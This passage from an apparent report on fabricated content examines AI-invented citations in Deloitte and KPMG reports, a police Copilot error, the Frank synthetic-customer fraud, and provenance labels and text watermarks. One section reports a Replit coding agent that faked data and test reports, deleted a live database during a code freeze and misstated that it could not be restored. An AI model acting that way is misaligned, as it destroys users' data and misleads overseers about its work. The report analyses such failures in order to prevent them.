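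South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy in 2026 because the reference list contained fictitious sources. The policy was still a proposal, so nobody had lost money or rights under it.

The false references in all three documents were mainly decorative, since officials had apparently settled on their proposals for other reasons. They still cause harm, because a teacher who reads the Newfoundland plan can't tell which recommendations come from research and which come from its writers' preferences, and may give both the same weight. The false references also cast doubt on the real ones. Deloitte's paid reports for governments raised the same difficulty.

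The US funding notices don't fit neatly into either group. The references probably didn't influence the department's decisions, so in that sense they were decorative. But the law required the larger grants to rest on evaluated programmes, and a reader would look for that evidence in the references. A false reference there can hide that a decision has no lawful basis, even if the officials who made it never read the list.

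### Why review failed

People often blame such failures on staff trusting AI too much. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output less scrutiny than it deserves. It is a problem especially with tools that are usually right, because a clerk who has read 200 accurate summaries in a row will find it hard to read the next one as if it might be false.

Automation bias doesn't fully explain these cases. The staff member in London found the mistakes, so that person did not trust the tool too much. In Birmingham, automation bias may explain why the intelligence manager accepted Copilot's answer. It can't explain why the silver commander and the other senior officers accepted it, if they didn't know that a machine had produced it. They trusted a colleague, which is normally sensible. For the US notices, nobody has established who compiled the references or whether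 anyone reviewed them.

After the silver commander wrote the Birmingham report, the most senior level of the force approved it and a committee of outside organisations considered it. Several reviewers can catch most errors if they check in different ways. For example, five reviewers who each independently catch half of all errors would together miss only about 3 per cent. But if all five read the sentence about West Ham, find it plausible and move on, the other four add nothing to the first one's check. Each may also check less carefully because four others are doing the same job.

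Cooke found that some of the report's information had not gone through the force's intelligence structure, and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the operation had not helped prepare the report. He considers this a serious failure of validation. He is probably right about the report as a whole, but the false match came from the intelligence manager, so sending it back through the same department would have helped only if someone else there had looked it up.

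The safety advisory group did not check the police claims because its members relied on the force for expertise on disorder. The force had also sent unusually many officers to the meetings, some of them very senior, and Cooke thinks it argued so strongly that members had "little or no option" but to accept a ban. Yet the mayor of Amsterdam had reported on the disorder within days of the Ajax match, and the Dutch justice inspectorate had published its own account the following May. The Home Affairs Committee pointed out that the events were a matter of public record. A council official could have found several of the exaggerations by reading the mayor's report.

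People outside the review process caught most of the errors. *The Sunday Times* obtained the Birmingham report and asked the Dutch police about it. In the United States, organisations that had just lost their grants looked up the seven articles. Like the lawyers who exposed invented cases in court, these outsiders had a reason to doubt what they were reading and checked it against independent sources.

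The inspectorate's final report, which Police Professional covered in September, recommends that members of safety advisory groups declare any use of AI and always have a human verify its output. Chief constables would have to introduce quality checks for AI-assisted intelligence and risk assessments. People can only declare AI use they know about, and in January the chief constable of West Midlands Police did not know that AI had been involved. The inspectorate should also specify what counts as verification. Several people in Birmingham read the sentence about West Ham, but someone needed to check it against a list of the club's matches.

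## Consultants' reports, customer data and company systems

A client who buys a report, a customer list or a piece of software seldom sees the searches, drafts and spreadsheets behind it, and so relies on the supplier's word for where its contents came from. This is often sensible, because checking every footnote would mean repeating much of the work. But the client then has no easy way to tell a source that the supplier read from one that an AI tool invented.

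### Deloitte's review for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The department paid about A$440,000 for independent assurance that the system was working as intended, and published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed false references in it and alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025).

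The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released its correspondence about the errors. It begins with a journalist's email listing two books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a legal scholar. Crawford confirmed that neither book exists, although she had written blog posts with similar titles. Deloitte had cited one of the books on five pages. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams, cited with volume and page numbers, also appeared not to exist. A fourth reference, to a real article by Terry Carney, gave the right author, journal and issue but a false title.

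The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). Its summary of a court case brought by Deanna Amato had errors too. The case is real, but Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* called it fabricated. Exposing the false material cast doubt on a real case, as it did when the paediatrician's real patient was listed among fictional ones.

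Deloitte told the Department of Finance on 2 September that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. Asking a language model to complete a citation is risky because the model may make up the missing details, just as it may make up a potassium result when that line of a discharge summary is empty.

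Deloitte also told the Department of Finance that the employment department knew what had caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, disputed this. She wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologised immediately but had described the errors as badly transcribed references, without mentioning AI. By her account, the firm had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

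Deloitte added a disclosure to the revised report's methodology that it had used a language model to help analyse the system's computer code, which the department had agreed to in advance. The firm's letter listing the revisions does not mention any disclosure about the tools used on the citations. A reader could easily take the new passage as the explanation for the false references.

Deloitte said the corrections did not change its findings or recommendations. That is plausible for the findings about software defects, which presumably came from examining the system, but less plausible for any argument that relied on the missing legal sources. The firm called its check of the report an independent review, but its own chief risk officer directed it. In October the head of Deloitte Australia sent the department a letter of apology, in which Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review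 and oversight processes were not followed".

### The health workforce plan in Newfoundland and Labrador

Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem in Newfoundland and Labrador, the province whose education plan cited an imaginary film. In May 2025 the province published Deloitte's 526-page plan for dealing with its shortage of doctors and nurses. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* found at least four citations in it to papers that do not exist or appear not to.

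Two of them supported claims about money. One claim was that incentives to recruit and keep staff cost less in the long run than hiring and training replacements. To support it, Deloitte cited a cost-effectiveness study of rural nurses and attributed it to a team that included Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor. MacLeod said her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for it.

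The other claim was that recruiting locally is typically the most cost-effective strategy. Gail Tomblin Murphy, who was listed as a co-author of the paper cited for this claim, said the paper does not exist and that she had worked with only three of the six other people listed.

A third false reference supported the claim that respiratory therapists had more work and stress during the pandemic. Few people would dispute that, so removing the reference changes very little. The cost claims matter more, because a province deciding whether to spend its budget on bonuses, relocation or local training needs to know which is cheaper.

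In *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025), a Deloitte Canada spokesperson said that the firm had used AI for a few of the citations but not to write the report. The spokesperson added that the firm stood behind its recommendations and that the corrections would not affect the findings.

This defence may be right, since other studies could support the same claims. But if somebody wrote the claims first and then used AI to find support for them, the recommendations were never based on the references, and the firm would need to say what they were based on. Alaska's education department had the same difficulty when it replaced its invented studies with real ones that didn't support its resolution.

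### KPMG's report on AI

KPMG, another large accounting and consulting firm, published a report in October 2025 on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* revealed errors in the report in June 2026. GPTZero sells a tool for detecting false citations and promotes it in the article, so it has a commercial interest in finding as many as possible.

GPTZero found that only five of the report's 45 citations were accurate, while 28 were garbled versions of real sources and 12 were too vague to match with any source. It treats a paraphrased title as a possible hallucination, which is sometimes harsh. For example, KPMG cited a Škoda page called "Laura: In-Car Experience with ChatGPT". The carmaker's announcement has a different title and date, but it is about the same voice assistant, and anyone looking for it would probably find it.

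GPTZero also judged whether the sources supported KPMG's claims, for the 33 citations it could match. Combining its two lists gives these totals:

| GPTZero's verdict on the citation | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucinated | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the accurate citations supported the claims no better than the garbled ones. For instance, KPMG gave the correct title of a magazine article about the bank UBS, but the article did not describe AI agents. The source for a claim about the Dutch telecoms company KPN mentioned only human agents. A claim about AI agents at a Japanese railway appeared to rest on a 2019 press release that did not mention AI. A tool that only looks up titles would have passed the UBS citation and flagged the harmless one about Škoda.

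The Financial Times verified the errors in KPMG's report, according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*. UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed what KPMG had written about them, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. These four organisations are in a good position to know which AI systems they use. The case against the report therefore doesn't depend on GPTZero's scoring. KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation.

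By then the report had been public for about eight months. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warns of "secondary hallucinations", in which people and AI systems repeat a false claim because it came from a respected firm. Someone who repeated the UBS claim and cited KPMG would be citing the source accurately, even though the claim was false.

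### Four million customers who did not exist

In March 2025, a New York jury convicted Charlie Javice, the founder of Frank, of defrauding JPMorgan Chase when it bought the company. The fraud relied on synthetic data, meaning artificial records that a program generates to resemble real ones. Researchers and software engineers use such data legitimately, often to protect people's privacy.

Charlie Javice was the CEO of Frank, a startup that helped American students apply for financial aid. In 2021 she told JPMorgan that Frank had 4.25 million users, defining a user as someone who had signed up for an account. Frank had about 300,000. When the bank asked for proof, Javice and a colleague, Olivier Amar, asked Frank's director of engineering to create a synthetic data set. He questioned whether this was legal and refused. Javice then hired an outside data scientist, according to the U.S. Attorney's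 Office for the Southern District of New York (*Startup CEO Charlie Javice Sentenced To 85 Months In Prison*).

The data scientist, Adam Kapelner, testified that he had made the new users by recombining data from the real ones, and that Javice would not tell him why she needed them. One of the made-up users, Katherine Gordy, had an address, a phone number and financial details. Kapelner told the jurors, "Ms. Gordy does not exist," according to Bloomberg Law's *Charlie Javice Convicted of Defrauding JPMorgan Over Deal* (2025).

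JPMorgan Chase's *Complaint* (2022), from the bank's earlier lawsuit, quotes emails about how to make the list convincing. Javice asked whether the fake email addresses would "look real with an eye check". Kapelner answered that they would look fake, so they used a "unique ID" instead, a random code that stands in for private information. JPMorgan had accepted such codes for privacy reasons, and assumed that a customer without an email address would have an empty cell. On Frank's list, the codes filled the email field but did not stand for any addresses.

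Javice's privacy objections also kept the list away from the bank. A data company called Acxiom examined it instead, and reported how many rows it had and how completely the fields were filled in. The file had 4,265,085 rows, exactly the number of customers in a spreadsheet that Frank had given JPMorgan. But even a clearly labelled synthetic list of that size could not have shown how many customers Frank had, because whoever generates such a list can choose its length.

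More elaborate statistical tests might not have helped much either. Good synthetic data has roughly the same mix of ages, places and colleges as the real data, so there is little in the file to give it away. Kapelner testified that a few calls to the supposed users would have exposed the data as fake. JPMorgan had about 350 people working on the deal and twice turned down offers to have an outside firm verify the data.

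Another potential buyer did better by asking whether a column counted individual visitors to Frank's website, according to the complaint. Javice admitted to Frank's investment bank that the data were mislabelled, and the bank insisted on telling the bidder that the column counted appearances in Google search results. The bidder dropped out less than a day later, though the complaint doesn't establish that the correction was the reason.

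Frank's real list also contained test entries. Kapelner noticed that one phone number appeared 676 times under different names. It belonged to an employee whose job was to test the sign-up form, so some of the roughly 293,000 accounts counted as genuine were left over from testing. This was an ordinary mistake, and it changed the total by about 0.2 per cent.

After the sale, JPMorgan asked for the customer list so it could advertise to the students. Javice supplied names that she and Amar had bought from marketing companies. In a test mailing to 400,000 of them, 28 per cent of the emails arrived, compared with the bank's usual 99 per cent. JPMorgan then looked into Frank's records and found the synthetic list.

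### A coding agent and a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, posted on social media about building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. On 18 July he complained that the agent kept hiding faults by "creating fake data, fake reports" and was lying about a software test, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). This resembles the silent fallbacks of research agents, but Lemkin noticed it because he was watching closely.

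The agent then deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did this during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any changes to the live system, according to Fortune (2025).

In a video, Lemkin also described a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created. He said he had told it 11 times in capital letters "not to do this". The agent also destroyed real records, but it does not appear to have invented the people to replace them. Lemkin complained about fake data before he discovered the deletion, and The Register lists the fictional people as a separate error.

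Lemkin asked the agent to explain what had happened, and it replied that it had made "a catastrophic error of judgement". Such statements are weak evidence, because the same model that invented the data also wrote them. For example, it told him that he could not restore the database, but he tried and succeeded.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post reproduced by SFist (2025) that the agent had deleted live data, and called this "unacceptable". Masad said the company had begun automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones. Lemkin's account is the main source for the claims about invented data.

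Replit's remedy is to give the agent a separate database. NORAD also chose separation after its simulated attack reached the live display, but it is much cheaper for Replit. An agent working on a separate database can fill it with fictional people without affecting users of the live one. Separation wouldn't protect people from a false report the agent writes about its tests, because they read the report whichever database the agent used.

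### Who paid, and what contracts require

The Australian department asked Deloitte to return the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, and later confirmed that the firm would do so. This was a little over a fifth of the price, so taxpayers still paid for most of a report that Deloitte admitted was below standard. In Newfoundland and Labrador, the government had paid about C$1.6 million and was still "reviewing options related to compensation" in March 2026. According to FIPA, a freedom of information group, the provincial body that oversees accounting firms said it would not investigate. Shepherd, a policy expert at Carleton University, said in Medicine Hat News (2025) that a federal employee who submitted work based on false evidence would at least be reprimanded.

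KPMG's report had no single buyer who could ask for a refund, and the organisations it described had to correct its claims themselves. Lemkin got his data back, but he had already spent more than $800 on Replit beyond his monthly subscription.

JPMorgan paid $175 million for Frank. According to its complaint, it also paid the $105,000 bill for one of the purchased lists, because Frank had included it among the debts the bank took over. In September 2025 a judge sentenced Javice to 85 months in prison and ordered her and Amar to pay $287.5 million in restitution. The bank seems unlikely to recover the full amount, since Javice received about $21 million for her shares. She was free on bail during her appeal, according to Finance Magnates' *Forbes “30 Under 30” Alum Sentenced to 7 Years*.

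Changes to contracts have mostly concerned AI, because fraud was already illegal. Deloitte's 2023 contract for the Newfoundland health plan did not mention AI, according to paNOW's *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026). Companies bidding for the province's work must now state whether and how they intend to use AI, and the province can refuse, modify or audit that use.

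Among other provinces, Alberta asks companies to be able to explain their use of AI and to keep records in case of an audit. Saskatchewan and Nova Scotia require openness about AI in technology contracts, but those rules might not cover a health workforce plan. Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia had no such provisions in March 2026.

Disclosure rules depend on staff following them. Deloitte already had a policy of telling clients about its use of AI, but its Australian staff did not follow it. The right to audit is stronger, if officials use it. In both countries, though, outsiders found the false references after the governments had accepted and published the reports.

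A contract could also require the supplier to deliver a copy of every source it cites, as Judge Wingate's staff now attach each case to a draft order. This would expose invented references, whatever their origin. The government could withhold the final instalment until the copies arrive, which would be easier than asking for the money back.

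## Labels that say what a piece of content is

A label on mock content works only if it shows whether the content reports anything real, not just who or what made it, stays with the content when somebody copies it, and changes what a person or program does. Elsevier's sample reference lost its explanation when authors copied it. In the Hawaii drill, the recording repeated the word "exercise", but one officer still sent a live alert.

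The markers that do best on all three counts are rather dull. They are values that can never be real.

### Values that can never be real

Nobody can buy the domain name example.com, though it looks like any other. Eastlake and Panitz (1999), in *Reserved Top Level DNS Names*, list it among three names that the internet's naming authority keeps for use in examples. They also set aside four endings, including .test for trying out software and .invalid for names that obviously shouldn't work. They worried that test code could "escape from the testbed" and run on the public internet.

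Suppose an engineer fills a test database with customers whose email addresses end in .invalid, and a colleague connects it to the live mailing system by mistake. No messages are delivered, even if nobody notices that the addresses are fake. The label is part of the address, so anyone who copies the address copies the label too. The software being tested still behaves normally because the addresses have the right format.

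*IPv4 Address Blocks Reserved for Documentation* (Arkko, Cotton and Vegoda, 2010) describes three blocks of network addresses, the numbers that computers use to find one another, reserved for use in examples. Each block contains 256 addresses, and network operators should filter out any traffic that uses them. A fourth block had also appeared in examples, but it wasn't on the reserved list, so a registry could assign it to a real network. Regularly using certain values in examples gives no protection unless the body that issues real values agrees never to issue them.

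Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, reserves telephone numbers for use in television and radio drama. Ofcom's *Numbers for drama* lists 1,000 numbers in each of 15 areas, such as 020 7946 0000 to 0999 for London, that phone companies can't give to customers. Ofcom's *Telecoms numbering* (2010) says the numbers are on a protected list, which companies may use to block calls that appear to come from them. American practice is looser. Films there traditionally use numbers containing 555, but the BBC's *The 20,000 fake phone numbers* notes that some of those are working lines.

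A reserved value can still fail if software ignores the reservation. From at least February 2020, anyone who set up a dummy account at example.com in Microsoft's Outlook email program received the settings for mail servers at Sumitomo Electric, a Japanese company. *Microsoft mishandling example.com* traced this to an entry in a Microsoft database and warned that Outlook might have been sending test passwords to those servers. The public internet records for example.com were correct throughout and showed that the domain accepts no mail. Microsoft has since fixed the fault, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft has finally fixed a bizarre issue that saw it reroute traffic*.

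Journalists mark missing facts with "TK", short for "to come". They misspell it on purpose, because few English words contain those two letters together and a quick search finds the gaps. Technical writers at GitHub type TODOCS where something is missing, and GitHub's *Using the TODOCS placeholder to leave notes* explains that an automatic test fails if the string is still in a file. Buttondown's *TK reminders in the editor* (2025) describes newsletter software that highlights each TK and shows a "friendly warning" before the writer sends the newsletter. GitHub's method is closer to failing closed, since a writer in a hurry can ignore a warning.

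Sample citations could work in the same way. The agencies that issue identifiers for papers would have to permanently reserve a range of them, publishers would have to use that range in every sample reference, and journal software would have to refuse any manuscript that cites an identifier from it. The refusal would prevent most of the mistaken citations. Harzing's percentages imply that more than half of the papers citing Elsevier's phantom article appeared in Elsevier's own conference series, so one rule in the publisher's production software could have caught all of those papers.

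A test patient in a hospital database could likewise have a reserved patient number. A fictional patient in a journal should instead be marked in the paper's title, because other authors copy the title when they cite the paper but never mention a patient number. Titling the column "Baby boy blue (fictional case)" would have put the warning in every reference list that included it, which the journal's late labels could not do.

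The main limit of reserved values is that whoever chooses them must know the content is mock. A reference invented by a language model is therefore unlikely to use a reserved range. But reserved values could catch some silent fallbacks. If the sample customers in a sales program all had .invalid addresses, a one-line check could stop the report before anyone read it.

### The test label in health records

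Hospitals sometimes put test patients on a live system, for instance to check that a new app has connected to the right server. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records maintained by HL7, has a label for these patients with the code HTEST. HL7's *Security Labels* explains that the label marks a record that someone created to test an application. HTEST is one of the few labels in use that directly indicate whether a record is real evidence, and it applies whether a nurse made up the patient or a program generated it.

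Software can also act on the label. HL7 classes HTEST as a security label because different access rules might apply to test records. Anyone who receives a labelled record is supposed to pass the label on, but HL7 warns that labels work best when all the organisations exchanging data have agreed in advance to respect them. A recipient outside such an agreement may not recognise the label.

In *filtering test patients*, Wulfhorst (2021) asked other FHIR users how to identify test patients in a data stream and filter them out. Wulfhorst's organisation had set up the patients itself and knew they weren't real, but didn't know that the FHIR standard had a label for them.

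Levin (2025), in *Managing FHIR test resources on my prod server*, was already using the label on a live server. Several sources fed the server, and some of them sent test data, by mistake or as part of a test. An analytics system collected the server's data every 15 minutes, and it handled test patients correctly once Levin had labelled them. But if a source sent the same patient again, the server recreated the patient without the label.

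The server could keep its own list of test patients and restore the label whenever one reappears. *Test Data* (2023), a blog post on health-record security, recommends a similar rule, in which access control ensures that everything created or updated for a test patient has the label. The list wouldn't catch a test patient the first time it arrives, and that patient can be in the statistics within 15 minutes. Only the source can prevent that, by attaching the label before it sends anything.

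HL7 also has a label, AIAST, for records that AI has influenced. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide still in its trial stage, requires the label on every such record, even if AI supplied only one element. According to the guide, the label doesn't indicate how much the AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result.

In the imaginary GP practice that processed 1,000 hospital letters a month, all 1,000 summaries would have the AIAST label, including the 10 with serious mistakes. A doctor knows to disregard a record labelled HTEST, but would have to be careful with all 1,000 AIAST summaries because the label doesn't show which 10 are wrong. The guide does allow labels on single elements, which would at least show that a diagnosis came from AI when the blood results beside it did not.

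### A history of one football match

A fuller record would show where each piece of content came from. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published PROV, a general model for such records, in 2013. PROV describes history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with a history, such as a report or a single sentence. An activity is something that uses entities or produces new ones, such as a search. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for the activity.

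West Midlands Police kept no such record of the nonexistent match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham, but the force's later account contains enough detail to write one.

| Entity | Activity that produced it | Entities used | Agents responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email of 5 September | Copilot search | None recorded | Intelligence manager, Copilot |
| Tactical plan | Adding the match to the plan | Email of 5 September | Silver commander |
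| Report of 23 October | Writing the report | Tactical plan | Silver commander |

Anyone who traces the report back to its source finds a Copilot search with no fixture list or web page to support it. A reviewer could see this in a minute. Software could also find it by requiring every factual claim to trace back to something other than a chatbot's answer.

PROV has no standard field for whether an entity reports anything real, but it can record a check. If somebody had looked up West Ham's past matches, the table would have another row, with the fixture list under "entities used". HL7's guide includes a similar example, which lists a human verifier, the AI that wrote the text, and the clinical records and prompt the AI received. That is much more informative than AIAST alone. But a name in the verifier's field proves only that somebody accepted responsibility, and HL7 makes the whole history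 optional, so readers can't conclude anything from a missing one.

The history is also stored separately from the text and linked to it by an identifier, so an officer who copies the sentence about West Ham into an email will normally not copy the history with it.

### Signed credentials and how they disappear

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, tries to attach a file's history to the file itself. Its Content Credentials store that history in a "manifest" (C2PA, 2025). The camera or program that makes a file calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the file does. It stores the hash in the manifest with statements about how it made the file, then signs the manifest with a secret key. If someone later alters the content or the statements, the hash or the signature no longer matches.

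The signature shows who made the statements and that nobody has altered them since. A properly signed PDF of the Alaska school board's resolution would have had valid credentials even though it contained four references to studies that don't exist. The World Privacy Forum notes that C2PA is not intended to determine directly whether content is trustworthy. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the specifications fall short even at verifying provenance.

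Tampering with a C2PA manifest leaves evidence, but deleting it doesn't, and the group's security guidance states that C2PA offers no protection against a manifest's complete removal. Removing one rarely takes effort or bad intent. A screenshot creates a new file with the same picture but none of the history. Converting a document to plain text keeps only the characters, and pasting a paragraph into an email generally keeps only the words and perhaps the formatting. A website that compresses uploaded pictures may write new files without the old metadata.

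If a picture loses its credentials, software can recover them using a watermark hidden in the picture and a fingerprint of the picture kept in a database. *Content Credentials*, by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, calls these Durable Content Credentials. They suit photographs better than single sentences, because a photograph has millions of pixels in which to hide a signal.

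Indicator, a publication about digital deception, measured how often these labels still appear when users see a post. For its first audit, in October 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five large platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* covers Indicator's second audit, in March 2026, which used more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

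These audits counted visible labels, so they don't show how often a platform deleted the credentials and how often it didn't read them. Some labels were clearly missing because the platform didn't read the credentials. According to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, Instagram seems to read one type of metadata and LinkedIn another. Pinterest reads both, but it recognised OpenAI's credentials and missed Google's because the two companies use different versions of the C2PA specification. Meta's tool used only the older type of metadata, so LinkedIn missed all its images. IPTC recommends that every AI tool include both types.

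All the platforms except Instagram improved between the two audits, but credentials are still too rare for their absence to be a reason to suspect an image. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that 15 of the 6,845 images (0.22 per cent) its monitoring project had analysed by mid-2026 had a manifest.

### Watermarks in the choice of words

A statistical watermark puts the marker into the words themselves, so it survives pasting. In the most common design, before the program writes each new token (a word or piece of a word), it uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. Readers don't notice, because both lists contain plenty of suitable words. Someone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens in a text.

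*Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) uses typical settings, with a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list and a bias of 1.5. That bias multiplies the odds of a green word by about 4.5, which raises a 25 per cent chance to about 60 per cent. But if a particular red word had a 99 per cent probability, the chance of a green one rises only from 1 per cent to about 4. Text with nearly fixed wording, such as a club's name or a legal formula, therefore contains little of the watermark.

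The detector compares the count with what chance would produce:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of words, G is the number of green words, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The score z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds the number expected by chance. With a cut-off of z = 4, the detector would wrongly flag about one human text in 30,000.

Suppose 45 per cent of the words in a watermarked text are green, because some of the wording was predictable. The table shows how the score changes when the text is edited or short.

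| Text | Words | Green words expected by chance | Green words found | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage as generated | 200 | 50 | 90 | 6.5 |
| Same passage with 15 per cent of the words deleted | 170 | 42.5 | 71 | 5.0 |
| Paraphrase that keeps 30 per cent of neighbouring word pairs | 200 | 50 | 62 | 2.0 |
| Single sentence as generated | 25 | 6.25 | 11 | 2.2 |

Deleting a word does extra damage because the next word's list depended on it, but the passage still passes easily. The paraphrase fails. The single sentence also fails, even unedited, because about 3 per cent of human-written sentences of that length would contain as many green words by chance. The sentence about West Ham in the Birmingham report was roughly this long.

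Recent tests in *ByteMark* (2026) fit this pattern. Researchers deleted 15 per cent of the words in watermarked texts, or inserted random tokens equal to 15 per cent of the length. Four of the five methods, including Google's SynthID and the green-list design, kept an AUC above 0.95. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random watermarked text higher than a random human one. Real users, however, have only one text and a fixed cut-off, and *ByteMark* cautions that a high AUC after editing doesn't guarantee a high detection rate at a cut-off chosen for unedited text.

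*MarkTune* (2025) notes that paraphrasing and translation are more realistic threats to text watermarks than random deletion, because deletion damages the text. It tested all three, along with synonym replacement, and its translation test put the text into another language and back. Which watermark resists paraphrasing best depends partly on how researchers test it. In *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026), one method came first when researchers set a 1 per cent false alarm rate using human texts, and another came first when they used unmarked texts from the same model.

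*VOW* (2026) compares several watermarks, most of them at a nominal false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, but uses 1 in 100 for one whose detector takes a lot of computation to run. A court system that screened a million human-written pages would wrongly flag about 10 at the first rate and 10,000 at the second.

Short texts remain the biggest obstacle to identifying mock content by its watermark. A fabricated citation, an invented blood result and a false fixture are all far too short. The stability study tested passages of 300 to 1,500 tokens, and even 300 is several times the length of a typical reference. People can also run an open-weight model on their own computers and leave out the watermarking step that favours green words. *MarkTune* trains the watermark into the model's weights to prevent this, and could still detect it after 1,500 further training steps.

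### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. It began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left the substance of Article 50's transparency duties unchanged, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, so the marking duty now covers both old and new systems.

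The European Commission has issued guidelines, and Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* also mentions a voluntary code of practice on marking. Because the code is voluntary, companies can choose different formats, and the Indicator audits show what happens when they do.

Organisations that use AI have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, text on matters of public interest. Usercentrics, a privacy software company, notes that the text is exempt if a person has reviewed it before publication, though the Act also requires that somebody take editorial responsibility for it.

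That exemption would cover many of the documents that caused trouble elsewhere. Deloitte's report for the Australian government had human reviewers and a firm that took responsibility for it, so it would probably have needed no label in Europe. It isn't clear that a police briefing for a safety advisory group or a lawyer's brief counts as text published to inform the public. Waiving the label for reviewed text is sensible if the reviewers check the facts, but in Birmingham nobody had looked up the match.

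China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in effect since 1 September 2025, require AI services to put a hidden label in each file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a reference number. Services must also add a visible label to content that might confuse the public, and include that label when users download or copy the content. Users can ask for a version without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a log for at least six months.

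Platforms in China must check content for the hidden label and show the public a notice if they find one. If there is no hidden label but the uploader declares that AI made the content, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform has only detected signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated. This handles uncertainty well, and Westlaw's notice on fake cases is worded with similar caution. But both kinds of notice address where the content came from, while readers mainly want to know whether it is true.

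### Whether a label about origin helps

Knowing where content came from is still useful when it changes what people do, as a "Copilot" label on the West Ham match might have done in Birmingham. Such a label is also easy to add and fairly objective. A program can attach it when it generates the text, whereas a label about truth requires someone to check whether the text is true.

Paquin (2025), in *Where are you from*, argues that "AI or not" isn't the most important question, because most editing tools now include AI. He would rather know where a file came from, who made it, how, and what happened to it afterwards. Those are better questions, and the answers would have exposed the Copilot search. But a document can be wrong even when all of them are answered honestly and completely. A summary of a hospital letter might correctly name the practice that made it, the tool used and the date,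 and still include a disease that the patient doesn't have.

An AI label can also mislead readers about unlabelled content, because people who learn to doubt labelled content may come to treat the rest as safe. NORAD's simulated attack, Nasdaq's $123.47 and Baby Boy Blue were all produced without a language model, so a rule for labelling AI output would have left all three unmarked. The label also becomes less useful once AI has helped with nearly every document in an office, because nearly every document then has the label and staff stop noticing it.

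An origin label seems worth attaching when it prompts a particular check. "AI summary, not yet compared with the hospital's letter" is better than "AI-generated", because it shows staff which check is missing and stops being true once they have done it. The practice can then replace the label with the name of the person who compared the two.

### Traces that nobody meant to leave

Chatbot text sometimes includes accidental markers of its origin. The clearest is a leftover remark, such as a note that the data in a table is illustrative, which arXiv's moderators treat as proof that the author did not read the table. Some chatbots also link statements to search results with codes that can turn into stray characters when a user pastes the answer elsewhere. ChatGPT adds a tag to many of the web addresses it supplies that identifies ChatGPT as the site that sent the visitor.

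These traces survive pasting better than most official labels because they are part of the text. Anyone can search for them or delete them, so a search finds mainly careless authors. They are evidence only of origin. A link with ChatGPT's tag may well lead to a real page that the chatbot found by searching, and a reference that the model invented from memory may have no tag.

Invented names are a subtler trace of machine-written text. Language models tend to produce likely names, so the same few keep turning up in unrelated texts. "Sarah Chen" has become a well-known example. In a June 2026 post that Techdirt republished, Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, described a website called News-USA Today that had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months, including Sarah Chen, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. After the EFF tried to contact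 the site, the site published another story that quoted a fictitious executive director.

The EFF could be certain because it knows who works there. An editor without a staff list might reasonably question the name Sarah Chen, but many real people have it. Deleting every expert with that name would remove some real ones and still leave the fake expert Mikko Kopponen in the story.

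## Checks between a draft and the record

People can label mock content only if they know it is mock. If nobody knows, it can still be caught at four later points: when a data source fails, when someone looks up a reference, when a number is copied from a results file into a report, and when a person approves or signs the finished document.

### Stopping when a source fails

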